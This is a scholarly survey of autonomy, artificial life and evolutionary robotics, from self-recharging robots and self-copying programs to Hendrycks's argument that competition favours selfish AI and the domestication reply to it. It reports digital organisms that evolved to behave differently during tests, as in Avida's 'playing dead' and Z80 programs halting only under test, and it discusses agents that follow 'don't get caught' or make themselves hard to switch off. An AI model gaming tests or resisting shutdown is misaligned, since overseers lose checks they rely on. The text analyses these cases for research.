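| Before the inversion | For turning towards light | For keeping neurons in range, by way of light-seeking |
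| Just after the inversion | Still for turning towards light, but failing | Now disturbing the pattern they helped to maintain |
| After recovery | No selection history of their own | For keeping neurons in range in the new conditions |

The last row is a problem for the selected-effects account, because the rebuilt connections obviously do something useful for the robot. In Millikan's version, however, a new product can derive its function from the mechanism that made it, if selection favoured that mechanism for making products of this kind. The rebuilt connections would then have the same function as the plasticity, which was to keep neurons in range and perhaps also to reach light.

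The organisational column depends on a generous choice of system. If the system is just the robot, the steering connections have no function in any row, because the robot doesn't need light and its neurons don't die when they leave their range. Di Paolo built in the rule that makes the neurons change, and a robot that never found another light would keep running until the simulation ended. The experiment therefore shows something close to adaptivity, but without precariousness.

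In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo returned to these models and extended them in connection with his question about habits. If a habit can be an autonomous system, the robot could be sustaining a way of behaving, which in turn keeps the network in the condition that produces the behaviour. The habit would be precarious in a sense, because it disappears if the robot stops enacting it. But a stricter theorist such as Jaeger would question whether losing a pattern of behaviour is enough like dying.

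An agent also doesn't need autonomy to cope with a disturbance that its ancestors never met. Di Paolo's *Evolving robust robots using homeostatic oscillators* describes another light-seeking robot, whose neurons oscillate rapidly around an average that sensory input cannot shift. A neuron's average activity therefore can't simply track where the light is, and the controller has to work through its continuous interaction with the surroundings. These robots keep seeking light after a sensor is inverted or removed. The evolved design seems to tolerate such changes, whereas the robots of 2000 recovered only after a long period of failure. An experimenter who saw only that both kinds of robot reached the light could not tell which had reorganised itself.

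### Whether software can produce itself

Functionalists hold that something is an agent because of how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. Jaeger himself says that living matter differs from non-living matter in its organisation, not its composition. Functionalists can reply that, if so, a program with the right organisation should be autonomous too.

The founders of the theory gave functionalists a useful example. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of autopoiesis in which simple particles move on a grid. A catalyst turns the particles into links, which join into a closed chain around it. Links sometimes decay, but the chain stops newly made links from drifting away, so they can fill the gaps. The virtual cell thus makes its own boundary, which keeps the production going.

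Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, contrasts this model with the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Rosen defined an organism as a system in which each part is made by something inside the system, whereas a machine's parts are always made by something outside it. He counted software running on hardware as a machine. Stepney finds his definition strikingly similar to autopoiesis, although he reached the opposite conclusion about virtual systems. She also calls his work notoriously opaque and notes that those who have tried to clarify it disagree about whether virtual life is possible.

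The opposing argument begins with the genetic code. Triplets of DNA letters could have stood for different amino acids, so the code does not follow from chemistry alone. In that respect, the informational level of a cell resembles a virtual machine running on its molecules, and other materials could presumably support the same relations. Stepney reports that an experiment with an automata chemistry, a simulated chemistry whose molecules are small computing devices, has demonstrated a form of semantic closure. In semantic closure, symbols direct the building of the machinery that reads them. She assumes that virtual life is possible, but says that no existing system meets her full requirements of autopoiesis, agency and open-ended adaptation.

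Jaeger accepts that algorithms can simulate self-production, including cellular automata and programs that rewrite their own rules, but he objects that the simulation is not itself a self-producing system. In a cell, the genome codes for the enzymes that read it, and these enzymes work only after folding under conditions that the whole cell maintains. The "software" builds the "hardware", which in turn copies and activates the "software". A virtual cell never builds any part of the processor that runs it. Organisms lack the separation between program and hardware that engineers create so that one machine can run many programs.

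He also rejects the broader idea that every physical process, and therefore life, is a computation. He argues that Alan Turing's model of computation describes what a person does when calculating by rote. A physical process isn't a computation just because a computer can approximate it. This seems right, but a functionalist needs only the narrower claim that one particular kind of organisation can exist in software.

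The dispute is about whether simulated self-production is real self-production, as a simulated calculation is a real calculation, or is more like a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet. Functionalists can say that the processor belongs to the virtual cell's environment, and that within that environment the cell makes all its own parts. A bacterium doesn't make the water it swims in or the laws of chemistry either.

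Jaeger's best answer to this is that the programmer has fixed in advance everything a virtual particle can do, so the virtual cell lives in what he calls a small world, where all problems are well defined. Real molecules have properties that nobody specified, and organisms keep finding uses for them. Rocha makes the related point that a cell doesn't have to describe how its proteins fold, because the laws of matter determine that. This part of the dispute is at least partly testable. If a virtual world kept producing new kinds of structure that its rules did not obviously contain, Jaeger's distinction would look less secure, although he could still say that those structures were implicit in the program.

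Precariousness, which may look like a simpler test, separates living things from programs only by degree. An operator can save a program, switch off the computer and restore everything exactly as it was, but some living things can also be suspended. Stepney classifies spores and dehydrated cells as capable of living, even though no living process is going on in them. Unlike a saved program, they have no backup copy, and they can't be stored forever.

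The hardest case would be a robot that gathered its own materials, replaced its own worn parts and manufactured the processors that ran its controller. It would produce the conditions of its own existence in a way that a virtual cell does not. Jaeger says that robotic hardware doesn't help as long as the software runs on an ordinary digital computer, so he would have to exclude this robot because of how its computer works rather than because it fails to make itself. The definition by Barandiaran and colleagues could include the robot if it regulated its own activity to keep itself going, whether its design came from an engineer or from selection.

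## Does self-preserving behaviour evolve when no fitness function asks for it?

A robot can act in ways that keep it running whether or not philosophers would call it autonomous. Experiments can show how such behaviour arises only if the agents can die early. The food-sharing experiment could not show this, because every robot lasted exactly one generation whatever it did. In some experiments that do allow early death, the researchers supplied a score, a battery and a charger, while in others they supplied little more than a computer's instruction set. The less the researchers built in, the harder it is to attribute the behaviour to their design.

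### A robot that returns to its charger

Floreano and Mondada (1996), in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, evolved neural networks to drive the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 55 millimetres across. The robot ran in an arena of 40 by 45 centimetres, with a simulated battery that ran down in 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. One corner of the floor was black, and the battery refilled instantly whenever the robot passed over that corner. A small tower of lamps above it gave the only light in the room. The robot had sensors for nearby walls, light, floor brightness and battery level.

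The population consisted of 100 networks, according to Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, and they took turns driving the same robot. At each step, a network earned

$$\Phi = V\,(1-i)$$

where $V$ is the average speed of the wheels and $i$ is the reading of the most active wall sensor, both between 0 and 1. Steps on the black patch earned nothing. The program added up these amounts over the robot's life, which ended when the battery was empty or after 150 steps, and divided the total by 150. The formula has no term for the battery or the charger, and a robot could do reasonably well by spinning in open space.

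The experiment ran for 240 generations over ten days, but would have taken about six years with the real battery. The robot controlled by the best network of the last generation returned to the charger when about 10% of its charge was left, some five steps before it would have stopped. It turned round on the patch and left immediately. When Floreano and Mondada started it from four places at equal distances from the charger, it avoided the charger with a full battery and drove straight there with a nearly empty one. When they switched off the lamps, the robot drove much as usual until its battery ran low, then circled in the middle of the arena, probably searching for the light.

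One unit in the network seems to have controlled the return. Its activity stayed low while the battery was well charged and rose steadily once the charge became critical, until the robot reached the patch. The unit's activity also varied with the robot's position and direction, so it worked as a rough map of the arena, though nobody had designed it to.

The score rewarded survival indirectly, because the robot earned it step by step. A robot that earned 0.7 at every step would score 0.23 on a single battery charge and 0.7 if it lasted all 150 steps, so recharging could triple its score. The experiment shows that selection can produce self-preserving behaviour when the experimenter rewards something that takes time, but not that it does so when a longer life brings no reward.

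The timing of the return fits this explanation. A robot that recharges with five steps left needs three visits in 150 steps, while one that recharges at half charge needs five visits. The robot gains no fitness for a few steps during each visit, so selection favours recharging late. If selection had favoured only staying alive, the robot could have stayed on the patch.

The robot still missed the patch from a few starting positions, usually by millimetres. A repeat run with different starting weights produced similar performance in 150 generations. But when obstacles stood in the arena from the start, the robots never learned to reach the charger regularly. Adding the obstacles later helped only partly, even after almost 1,000 hours. Floreano reports in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, however, that populations of charger robots adapted very rapidly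 to other important changes in their surroundings.

Floreano and Mondada suggested repeating the experiment without the fitness function and copying the robots that lived longest. That would remove the reward for speed, but the robots would then be scored on lifespan.

### Agents that can starve

Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev used no fitness function in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* (2001). Their simulated agents live in a row of 900 cells, where patches of grass appear at random. An agent sees only its own cell and the two beside it. At each step it rests, moves, jumps several cells, eats or tries to mate. Every action uses energy, and an agent that runs out dies. When two neighbours mate, their child inherits a mixture of their network weights with small mutations, and they give it some of their energy.

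Resting costs 1 unit of energy, eating 2, moving 4, and jumping or trying to mate 20. A patch of grass yields 200 units and a newborn receives 1,000. Two inputs to the network depend on the agent's energy $R$. Burtsev and colleagues call them motivations, one for food and one for mating:

$$M_E = \max\left(1 - \frac{R}{10{,}000},\ 0\right), \qquad M_R = \min\left(\frac{R}{5{,}000},\ 1\right)$$

A newborn with 1,000 units has a food motivation of 0.9 and a mating motivation of 0.2. At 8,000 units, food motivation is 0.2 and mating motivation is 1.

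The 200 founders began with the same hand-written instincts. They ate grass in their own cell, moved towards grass next to them, tried to mate with any neighbour, and jumped away if they had neighbours on both sides. The connections from the two motivation inputs started at zero, so any use of them had to evolve.

Burtsev and colleagues ran populations with and without working motivation inputs at three levels of food. When grass was scarcest, both populations died out. At the middle level, only the population with working inputs survived. When grass was plentiful, both survived, but the population with working inputs became larger.

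Without the inputs, agents kept the reflexes for eating and mating and evolved one new rule, to rest when nothing was in sight. With the inputs, hungry agents stopped trying to mate and concentrated on food, while well-fed agents mainly tried to mate. Eating first helps because an attempt to mate uses 20 units even if the neighbour doesn't respond, so ten failed attempts use as much as a whole patch of grass provides. An agent that waits until it has eaten is more likely to be alive to mate later.

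This is self-preserving behaviour without a fitness function, but evolution produced only part of it. The researchers wrote the reflex to eat and designed the hunger signal, and selection then connected that signal to the choice between food and mating. Their evidence consists of example runs, so it is hard to say how reliably the difference appears. The word "purposeful" in the title is also stronger than the result requires, because an input that rises as energy falls is a motivation only as Burtsev and colleagues define the term.

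### Robots that spread their genomes by meeting

In Burtsev's world the agents create new agents. Real robots can't do that, so researchers who want to evolve them without a fitness function need another way for genomes to multiply. *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents* (Bredeche and Montanier, 2010) addresses this problem for a fixed number of robots. A longer article, *Environment-driven distributed evolutionary adaptation in a population of autonomous robotic agents* (Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, 2011), explains their algorithm, mEDEA, in detail.

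Each of 100 simulated robots carries a single genome, which controls it for a generation of 400 steps and which it broadcasts to nearby robots throughout. At the end of the generation, the robot deletes its genome, picks one at random from those it has received, mutates it, and starts again. A robot that has received none stands still until a passing robot sends it one.

Bredeche and colleagues ran 75 generations in which a robot only had to meet others, then abruptly added a need for energy. Each step now used one unit, a robot could store 400, and each food item gave 100. A robot that ran out stopped, and its genome was lost. A full store lasted exactly one generation, so a robot that started half full had to find at least two food items to last the generation.

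Bredeche and colleagues report that the algorithm coped well with the unknown environment and the sudden change, and they also ran it on 20 real robots. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014) explain in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* that genomes that make a robot move around spread much faster in this system than those that make it stand still, because a moving robot meets more robots.

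Finding food matters for the same reason, since a robot without energy can't go on spreading its genome. But finding food can conflict with staying near other robots. A robot that feeds alone in a distant corner keeps running but passes on nothing, while one that stays in a crowd may spread its genome widely and then run out of energy. Selection favours the compromise that leaves the most copies of the genome, even if another behaviour would keep the robot running longer.

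Because mEDEA deletes every genome after 400 steps, a genome persists only through copies in other robots. *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics* describes a slightly different version in which a robot can also select its current genome for the next generation, so a genome can sometimes stay in the same robot.

Bredeche and colleagues also limited the consequences of running out of energy. At the end of a generation, the program gave stopped robots enough energy for slightly more than one generation, though they still had to wait for a new genome. A robot that ran out of energy therefore lost its genome but was never permanently removed. The population could still die out if no robot met another during a generation.

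Adding a score to such a system can make self-preservation less likely. Haasdijk and colleagues warn that selecting for a task can produce "self-destructive" behaviour, such as robots neglecting their batteries while they work. In their system, the environment determines which genomes reach other robots, and each robot then chooses among the genomes it received using the credits each has earned. In simulations with 100 robots that collected coloured pucks, this improved task performance without making the robots worse at coping with their environment.

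### Programs written to copy themselves

Researchers can write a program that copies itself in a computer's memory, then leave it to run and see which variants remain.

*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that the mathematician Nils Barricelli began in 1953. He filled a row of up to 512 cells with numbers. In every generation, each number copied itself to the cell that many places away, to the right if it was positive and to the left if negative. If two numbers landed on the same cell, a rule produced a changed number or deleted both. Groups of numbers appeared that reproduced together. Some repaired themselves after damage, and others were parasites that could reproduce only beside a host, although Barricelli had written no rule for repair or parasitism.

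The best-known parasites arose in Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) explains that Tierra's programs have no goals and no score. They receive time to run and can read and modify nearby memory. Ray wrote the first program, an 80-instruction "ancestor" that copied itself into free memory. Random errors changed some of the copies. When memory filled up, a routine called the reaper removed programs, mostly the oldest, though a program that caused errors moved up the queue for removal.

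Shorter programs can copy themselves faster, and a program can become shorter by losing its copying instructions. Parasites of 45 instructions evolved that lacked this code and ran the copying code of neighbouring programs instead. A parasite couldn't reproduce alone, so in one sense it was less self-sufficient than its ancestor, but its lineage spread because hosts were common. This result counts against the idea that selection without a fitness function tends to make agents more independent.

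Avida, a similar system, also starts with a handwritten ancestor, but it gives more running time to programs that carry out certain calculations. It produced perhaps the most striking case of apparent self-preservation, which Lehman and colleagues (2020) recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' stories about unexpected results. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study mutations without letting programs evolve to copy themselves faster. The system tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent.

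Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always gave programs the same inputs, which differed from those in the main environment. Some programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly outside it. When he made the test inputs random, some programs evolved to perform the speed-increasing calculations only some of the time. A program that performs them half the time has an even chance of passing. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each lineage and removing programs that exceeded their ancestors' speed.

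No fitness function rewarded playing dead, but the removal rule had the same effect, because any program that copied itself quickly in the main environment and slowly in the test had an enormous advantage. The programs only needed to respond differently to two sets of inputs, as the charger robot did to two battery levels. They didn't need to represent the test as a threat. The story shows how precisely selection can fit behaviour to a rule for removing agents, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

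### Programs that come to copy themselves

The systems described so far began with copying already in place. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a very simple programming language. Only 10 of the 256 byte values were instructions. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result and separated them again. While running, the code could overwrite itself or its partner. The system never added, removed or scored programs.

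Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. After 128 rounds they had taken over in only 3 runs out of 1,000, so the random starting programs rarely contained a copier that could spread immediately. Mutation wasn't necessary, since about half of the runs still produced a takeover without it and with a fixed pattern of pairings. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

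A newly formed copier is vulnerable because half of the time it is the second program in a pair, so its partner's code runs first and may destroy it. When the researchers placed one handwritten copier in a random population, it took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs.

Some of the later changes made copying more reliable. In one run, the first copier failed when it encountered zeros. Zeros then spread through the population, and a new family of copiers replaced the old one. In another language, with all the code on one long tape, successful copiers often carried a long stretch of useless code in front of the part that worked. Execution could begin anywhere on the tape, and starting in the middle of a copier usually caused an error. The padding probably reduced the damage, but it also left room for fewer copies.

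Copiers did not arise in every language. In a language with a single instruction, none arose from random programs, and the shortest copier the researchers could write took 60 bytes. None arose in a variant in which a copier could be written in 25 bytes either. Handwritten copiers spread well in both languages, so the difficulty was getting a first copier from random programs.

In July 2026, Knierim, Versari and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in *BFF*. Two of them, Agüera y Arcas and Versari, had also worked on the 2024 study.

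 The 2024 study could recognise a copier only after it had taken over. The new study used a direct test instead. It runs a candidate beside random bytes several times in a row, repeats this in independent trials, and checks how many of the 64 bytes reappear in the same places. With this test, Knierim and colleagues could compare the interacting programs with programs that they simply drew at random:

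| Source of programs | Programs tested per copier found |
|---|---|
| Interaction between programs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, as frequent as those written shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because programs are 64 bytes long. With it, the reading and writing positions can more easily start exactly one program apart, so the copy lands in the right place.

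Interaction is about six times as effective at producing copiers as drawing uniformly random bytes, but less effective than drawing random bytes from a better mixture. The same holds if programs are mutated gradually rather than replaced. When one byte in 200 is changed at a time, the best mixture produces one copier per 1.9 million programs. Knierim and colleagues also found that when they blocked interactions that joined separate pieces of code into longer ones, copiers still appeared but no longer took over.

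The result weakens the claim that interaction is an especially good way to find copiers. It doesn't show that copiers are common among random programs in general, because the better mixtures reflect some of the researchers' own knowledge. Interaction is still necessary for a copier to spread. This fits the claim that selection needs things that already reproduce, since chance can produce the first copier and selection among copies begins afterwards.

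Another study from July 2026, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* by Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, combined emergent copying with a task. The researchers started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80 microprocessor, divided them among 32 regions and gave each region a polynomial to calculate. A program that answered correctly was certain to be chosen for an interaction, before any energy penalty, while one that failed had a 30% chance. To copy itself, a chosen program still had to overwrite its partner with its own code.

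Copying and correct calculation evolved together. The first successful copiers used nearly all of their 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Programs that needed fewer bytes for copying later replaced them and used the freed bytes for calculation. These compact copiers also withstood mutations better, which explains why they still took over, though more slowly, when Cicala and colleagues removed the advantage for solving tasks.

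The researchers also made running time costly. A program that passed the test had a chance of interacting of

$$1 - C\,\frac{k}{512}$$

where $k$ is the number of steps it used and $C$ sets the size of the penalty. At $C = 0.3$, a program that used all 512 steps had a 70% chance, and one that stopped after 32 steps had a 98% chance. Larger penalties produced programs that stopped sooner, usually with an instruction to halt once they had the answer.

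In a minority of runs, programs evolved to halt only during the test. During the test, one of the processor's registers, a small storage location, held the task's input, which was nonzero 15 times out of 16. During interactions the register always held zero. Programs that halted when it was not zero saved energy in the test and still ran long enough to copy themselves afterwards. In Avida, too, an input that differed between test and ordinary running came to control the behaviour. Here, though, stopping early gave the program more opportunities to copy itself rather than saving it from removal.

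### How to tell adaptation from artefact

An agent that recharges in time or halts during a test can look adapted when it is not. Four kinds of control help to rule out other explanations for its behaviour.

In the charger experiment, a researcher could remove the link between score and copying by choosing parents at random from the 100 networks. If the robots still evolved to return with 10% of their charge left, the score would not explain the behaviour. Kuan and Salecha ran such a control for their Prisoner's Dilemma players.

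*Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017) points out that even without a fitness score, the environment selects among genomes when robots choose parents at random. Suppose one mEDEA robot meets ten others and another meets two, and every robot chooses at random from five genomes. On average, the first robot's genome gets two copies and the second's gets 0.4. Bredeche and colleagues note that this pressure disappears if every robot receives the genomes of all the others. A run with unlimited broadcasting range would therefore be a better control than random choice alone, because the genomes could only drift.

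Researchers can test whether inheritance matters by running the experiment without heredity, drawing new genomes in every generation so that nothing accumulates. The charger experiment tested about 24,000 networks in 240 generations. If the best of 24,000 random networks returned to the charger just as reliably, gradual improvement would not be needed to explain the result. Knierim and colleagues' random programs serve the same purpose, but the comparison depends on how those programs are generated. The interacting programs seem to have an advantage over uniformly random bytes but none over a better mixture.

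A neutral comparison population keeps inheritance and mutation but removes the effect of behaviour on which agents reproduce and die. The researcher records when births and deaths occur in the real population and repeats them at the same times in a second one, choosing the agents at random. The comparison is needed because useless traits can also spread to every agent. In a population that stays at 100 agents, a new mutation that doesn't affect reproduction has a 1% chance of eventually doing so. If 5,000 such mutations arise, about 50 will probably spread to every agent, and an observer could easily invent a purpose for one of them. Matching the births and deaths also reproduces any sudden fall in numbers, which makes a useless trait more likely to spread in this way.

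The most direct control is to remove the behaviour and count how many copies the agent leaves. To measure how much responding to the battery helps the charger robot reproduce, a researcher could fix its battery sensor at "full" and leave the rest of the network unchanged. If the robot then stopped returning to the charger, its score and, under simple roulette-wheel selection, its expected number of copies would fall to about a third of their previous values.

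It matters whether a component is removed before or after evolution. Burtsev and colleagues disabled the motivation inputs from the beginning, which shows whether a population does better when it can use them. But a population may find a substitute. When Cicala and colleagues removed the instruction behind the compact copying method and two related ones, a different copying loop evolved, although much more slowly. Removing a component from an evolved agent avoids this problem but can damage much more than the behaviour being studied. When Floreano and Mondada cut all the recurrent connections in their best network, the robot could no longer navigate at all, which reveals little about recharging in particular.

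### Whether the individual or the lineage persists

The experiments differ in what ends an individual's existence and in whether it can do anything about it.

| Experiment | What ends an individual | Behaviour that evolved | What the behaviour helps to persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger robot | Empty battery or 150 steps | Recharging just in time | The individual, whose score grows with its life |
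| Burtsev's agents | Loss of all energy | Not mating when hungry | The individual, which can mate later |
| mEDEA | Deletion after 400 steps or loss of energy | Moving about and meeting others | Copies of the genome in other robots |
| Tierra | The reaper | Using neighbours' copying code | The lineage |
| Avida with Ofria's test | Removal for copying faster | Not copying during the test | The individual and its lineage |
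| 32-byte programs | Overwriting | Halting during the test | The lineage |

Individuals evolved to preserve themselves when they could die early, could detect a sign of the danger, and left more copies if they survived. Burtsev's agents are the clearest case without a score or a test, but they started with a handwritten reflex to eat. The charger robot's behaviour is more impressive, and Floreano and Mondada examined it much more closely, but the robot's score rewarded a long life.

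The evidence for self-preservation is broader for lineages than for individuals, though part of it is trivial, because any lineage that exists at the end of a run has persisted, whatever it did. The informative results are the strategies that spread, such as parasitism and compact copying. Some of them made individuals less self-sufficient, and none required an individual to avoid dying.

It is still an open question whether individual self-preservation would evolve from random programs, with no score, because survival leads to more copies. An experiment could test this by changing only how much a program benefits from a long life. It would start with random programs, as Cicala and colleagues did, but without tasks, and would give the programs a way to reduce their risk of removal that also has a disadvantage. Starting from random code matters because agents that already have learned behaviour,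 such as language-model agents in survival simulations, might protect themselves before any selection had taken place.

Suppose that guarding itself cuts a program's risk of removal from 10% to 5% per round but reduces its chance of copying itself by a fifth. An unguarded program then lasts 10 rounds on average and a guarded one 20. If programs can copy themselves in every round and the population stays the same size, a guarded program leaves 1.6 times as many copies as an unguarded one (0.8 × 20/10), so guarding should spread. If programs can copy themselves only in their first round, a guarded program leaves 0.8 times as many, so guarding should disappear.

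The experimenter would have to place new copies far from their parents, so that a surviving parent couldn't help or hinder its relatives. Each condition would also need a neutral comparison population and a test in which the experimenter disables the guarding and counts the copies. If guarding spread only where a longer life meant more copies, selection for copying would explain it. If it spread equally in both conditions, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps a side effect of how the programs copy themselves.

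## Artificial and natural selection compared, and why control of reproduction matters

In the proposed experiment with guarded programs, nobody would score the programs, but the experimenter would still own the computer, set the population size and be able to end the run. Most evolved agents have even less independence, because people write the procedure used to select their parents. This is breeding, which often produces things that natural selection would not, such as seedless grapes. Whether artificial agents will come to preserve themselves at people's expense depends on how closely their evolution resembles natural selection, and especially on who decides which of them get copied.

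### Evolution in algorithms, AI development and nature

The table compares evolutionary algorithms with biological evolution and with AI development, which here means how companies and researchers produce successive models and build agents on them.

| | Evolutionary algorithms | AI development | Biological evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Mostly deliberate changes | Copying errors and recombination |
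| Copying fidelity | Exact, apart from mutations the program adds | Exact for copied files, loose for newly trained models | Very high, with occasional errors |
| Inheritance across lineages | Rare in most set-ups | Very common | Common in bacteria, rarer in animals and plants |
| Size of steps | Usually small, but adjustable | Often large | Mostly small genetic changes |
| From genome to body | Often a direct translation | Training | Growth and development |
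| Fitness | Usually a fixed score | Changes with customers, rivals and rules | Changes with the environment and other species |
| Who controls reproduction | The experimenter's program | Developers and users | The organisms, except under domestication |

Most random mutations don't help, but they also don't depend on anyone's ideas about what will work. Engineers usually change a model because they expect the change to improve it. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* compares this with aircraft design, which progressed partly by trial and error and partly because engineers understood aerodynamics.

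The longer a genome is, the more accurately it has to be copied. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate for animal and plant cells of at most one error per 10 billion base pairs. At that rate, copying a human genome of about 3 billion base pairs introduces at most 0.3 errors on average. Copying a 64-byte program in which every byte has a 1-in-200 chance of changing introduces an average of 0.32. The program's error rate per byte is about 50 million times the cell's rate per base pair, yet in both cases roughly three-quarters of the copies contain no errors. If the program were 640 bytes long, with the same 1-in-200 chance per byte, only 4% of its copies would be free of errors. Copying a model's files introduces practically no errors, so nearly all variation among AI systems has to come from other sources.

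Traits can also spread between lineages. Bacteria pass genes to neighbours that are not their offspring, and AI companies borrow ideas, data and code from one another. Suppose ten companies each maintain one model, and one model has a useful new memory system. If the other nine companies add it to their next versions, every model still has exactly one successor, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero. The share of models with the memory system still rises from 0.1 to 1, entirely through the transmission term. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection has less influence where traits pass between lineages this freely.

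Large steps weaken the resemblance further. A new language model may differ from its predecessor in design, size and training data all at once, and its developers don't need every intermediate version to be viable. Natural selection does, because each intermediate form has to survive and reproduce. (A small genetic change can occasionally have a large effect on the body, as when a single mutation gives an animal an extra limb.)

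Floreano and Keller explain that the translation from genome to agent can resemble biological development more or less closely. In the simplest case, the genome lists the strengths of a network's connections, and nothing resembling growth takes place. The closest counterpart to this translation in AI development is training, which turns a design and data into a working network. Fitness is also simplest in evolutionary algorithms. The charger robot earned points by the same formula in generation 240 as in generation 1. AI developers, by contrast, face new rivals, customers and laws, and organisms face competitors that are evolving too.

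Control of reproduction is easy to confuse with control of selection. *Real-World Robot Evolution* separates them, classifying robot systems by whether people take part in each. *Embodied artificial evolution* describes how a central loop controls both in mainstream evolutionary computing. In the mEDEA experiments, by contrast, nobody scored the robots, but a program deleted every genome on schedule.

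Reproduction is easier to control in physical robots than in software. People still have to assemble robots, because 3D printers can't make high-quality motors or logic boards. *Robot Evolution* recommends keeping robot reproduction in one place so that people can halt it. It also warns that evolving robots could do significant harm with only an animal's intelligence, especially if they cooperated in large numbers as ants and wasps do.

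### Darwinian spaces

Evolving populations differ in so many ways that asking whether AI development "is" natural selection may not be very informative. Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, which places populations in a "Darwinian space." Each dimension is a feature that a population can have to a greater or lesser degree. Paradigmatic cases have most of these features to a high degree, and marginal cases meet only the minimal conditions or fall short of one.

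Accurate copying is one such feature, provided it leaves some variation. Another is how smoothly fitness changes as the genome changes. Hinton and Nowlan's problem, where a genome with 19 correct connections was no fitter than one with none, is about as far from smooth as possible. A third is how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics. If two identical robots leave different numbers of copies because one started beside the food, the difference is luck and won't lead to adaptation. Godfrey-Smith also considers whether a population's members have specialised reproductive cells, as animals do but slime moulds do not.

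Empires are a marginal case because they grow and compete but don't clearly reproduce. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they reproduce at different rates but have no source of new variation.

Boudry and Friederich put most weight in their predictions about AI on whether intelligent agents direct the evolutionary process. Dennett had used this idea to describe the "de-Darwinizing" of human culture, in which people increasingly design their laws, languages and instruments instead of letting them drift. Agents can influence both which variants arise and which are selected. Boudry and Friederich consider selection more important, because agents who decide which mutants reproduce will steer evolution where they want even if the mutations are random.

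### Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AI

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would one day rule the world. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) develops the idea more rigorously. It argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise determine which systems survive. It also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are right, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

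Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet Lewontin's conditions easily. Armies, companies and individuals want different things from agents, so agents will vary. New agents will resemble old ones because developers copy code, reuse training data and imitate their competitors. And some agents will spread further than others. His version doesn't require literal reproduction, so the ten companies that came to share a memory system would count as a case of evolution.

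Hendrycks's examples show how harmful traits could spread without anyone wanting them. An agent with the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught", so the less scrupulous agent should generally perform better, and rival companies will have a reason to adopt it. An agent that a company has built into its daily operations is harder to switch off than one that works alone, so agents that make themselves indispensable should last longer. Hendrycks adds that evolutionary change depends on the number of generations, and that an AI generation could last only minutes.

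He cites the history of the field as evidence that competition erodes safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the basic rules, and its decisions are much harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither intended nor foreseen.

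This history shows that developers have repeatedly given up transparency for performance. It is much weaker evidence about selfishness, because nobody selected these systems based on how well they resisted being switched off.

### Domestication and the two meanings of "selfish"

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or refuse to breed from them, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness and many breeds have become docile. Darwin began his case for natural selection with breeding, including "unconscious" selection, in which people gradually change a breed merely by favouring the animals they like best. Users who switch from one AI system to another may be doing something similar.

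A population is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. A population goes feral when it regains control of its reproduction. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred fighting dogs, and an AI weapon that an army selected for lethality would be fully domesticated in this sense. Boudry and Friederich conclude only that the traits of a domesticated population depend on what its breeders want.

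They also argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of his terms partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's minimal conditions, which breeding also satisfies, to show that natural selection applies to AI. But his conclusion that it will produce selfishness relies on cases where nobody controls who reproduces, such as lions that kill the cubs of other males.

The word "selfish" causes a similar problem. Biologists sometimes call genes selfish because the genes that persist are those whose effects get them copied. In that sense, even the genes for a cocker spaniel's floppy ears are selfish, because people find the ears cute and breed more spaniels. But this doesn't make the spaniel selfish. Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, and he counts many cases in which an AI takes a person's job as selfish. A perfectly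 obedient program that wouldn't resist being switched off could still be selfish by that definition.

Hendrycks can fairly answer that harm doesn't require bad intentions, and his example of a parasite that drives an ant to the top of a blade of grass supports this. But that doesn't explain why breeders would keep selecting the harmful behaviour. *Instrumental succession* makes a related criticism of the wider debate, arguing that people often expect AI systems to behave like organisms even though AI systems were engineered rather than evolved.

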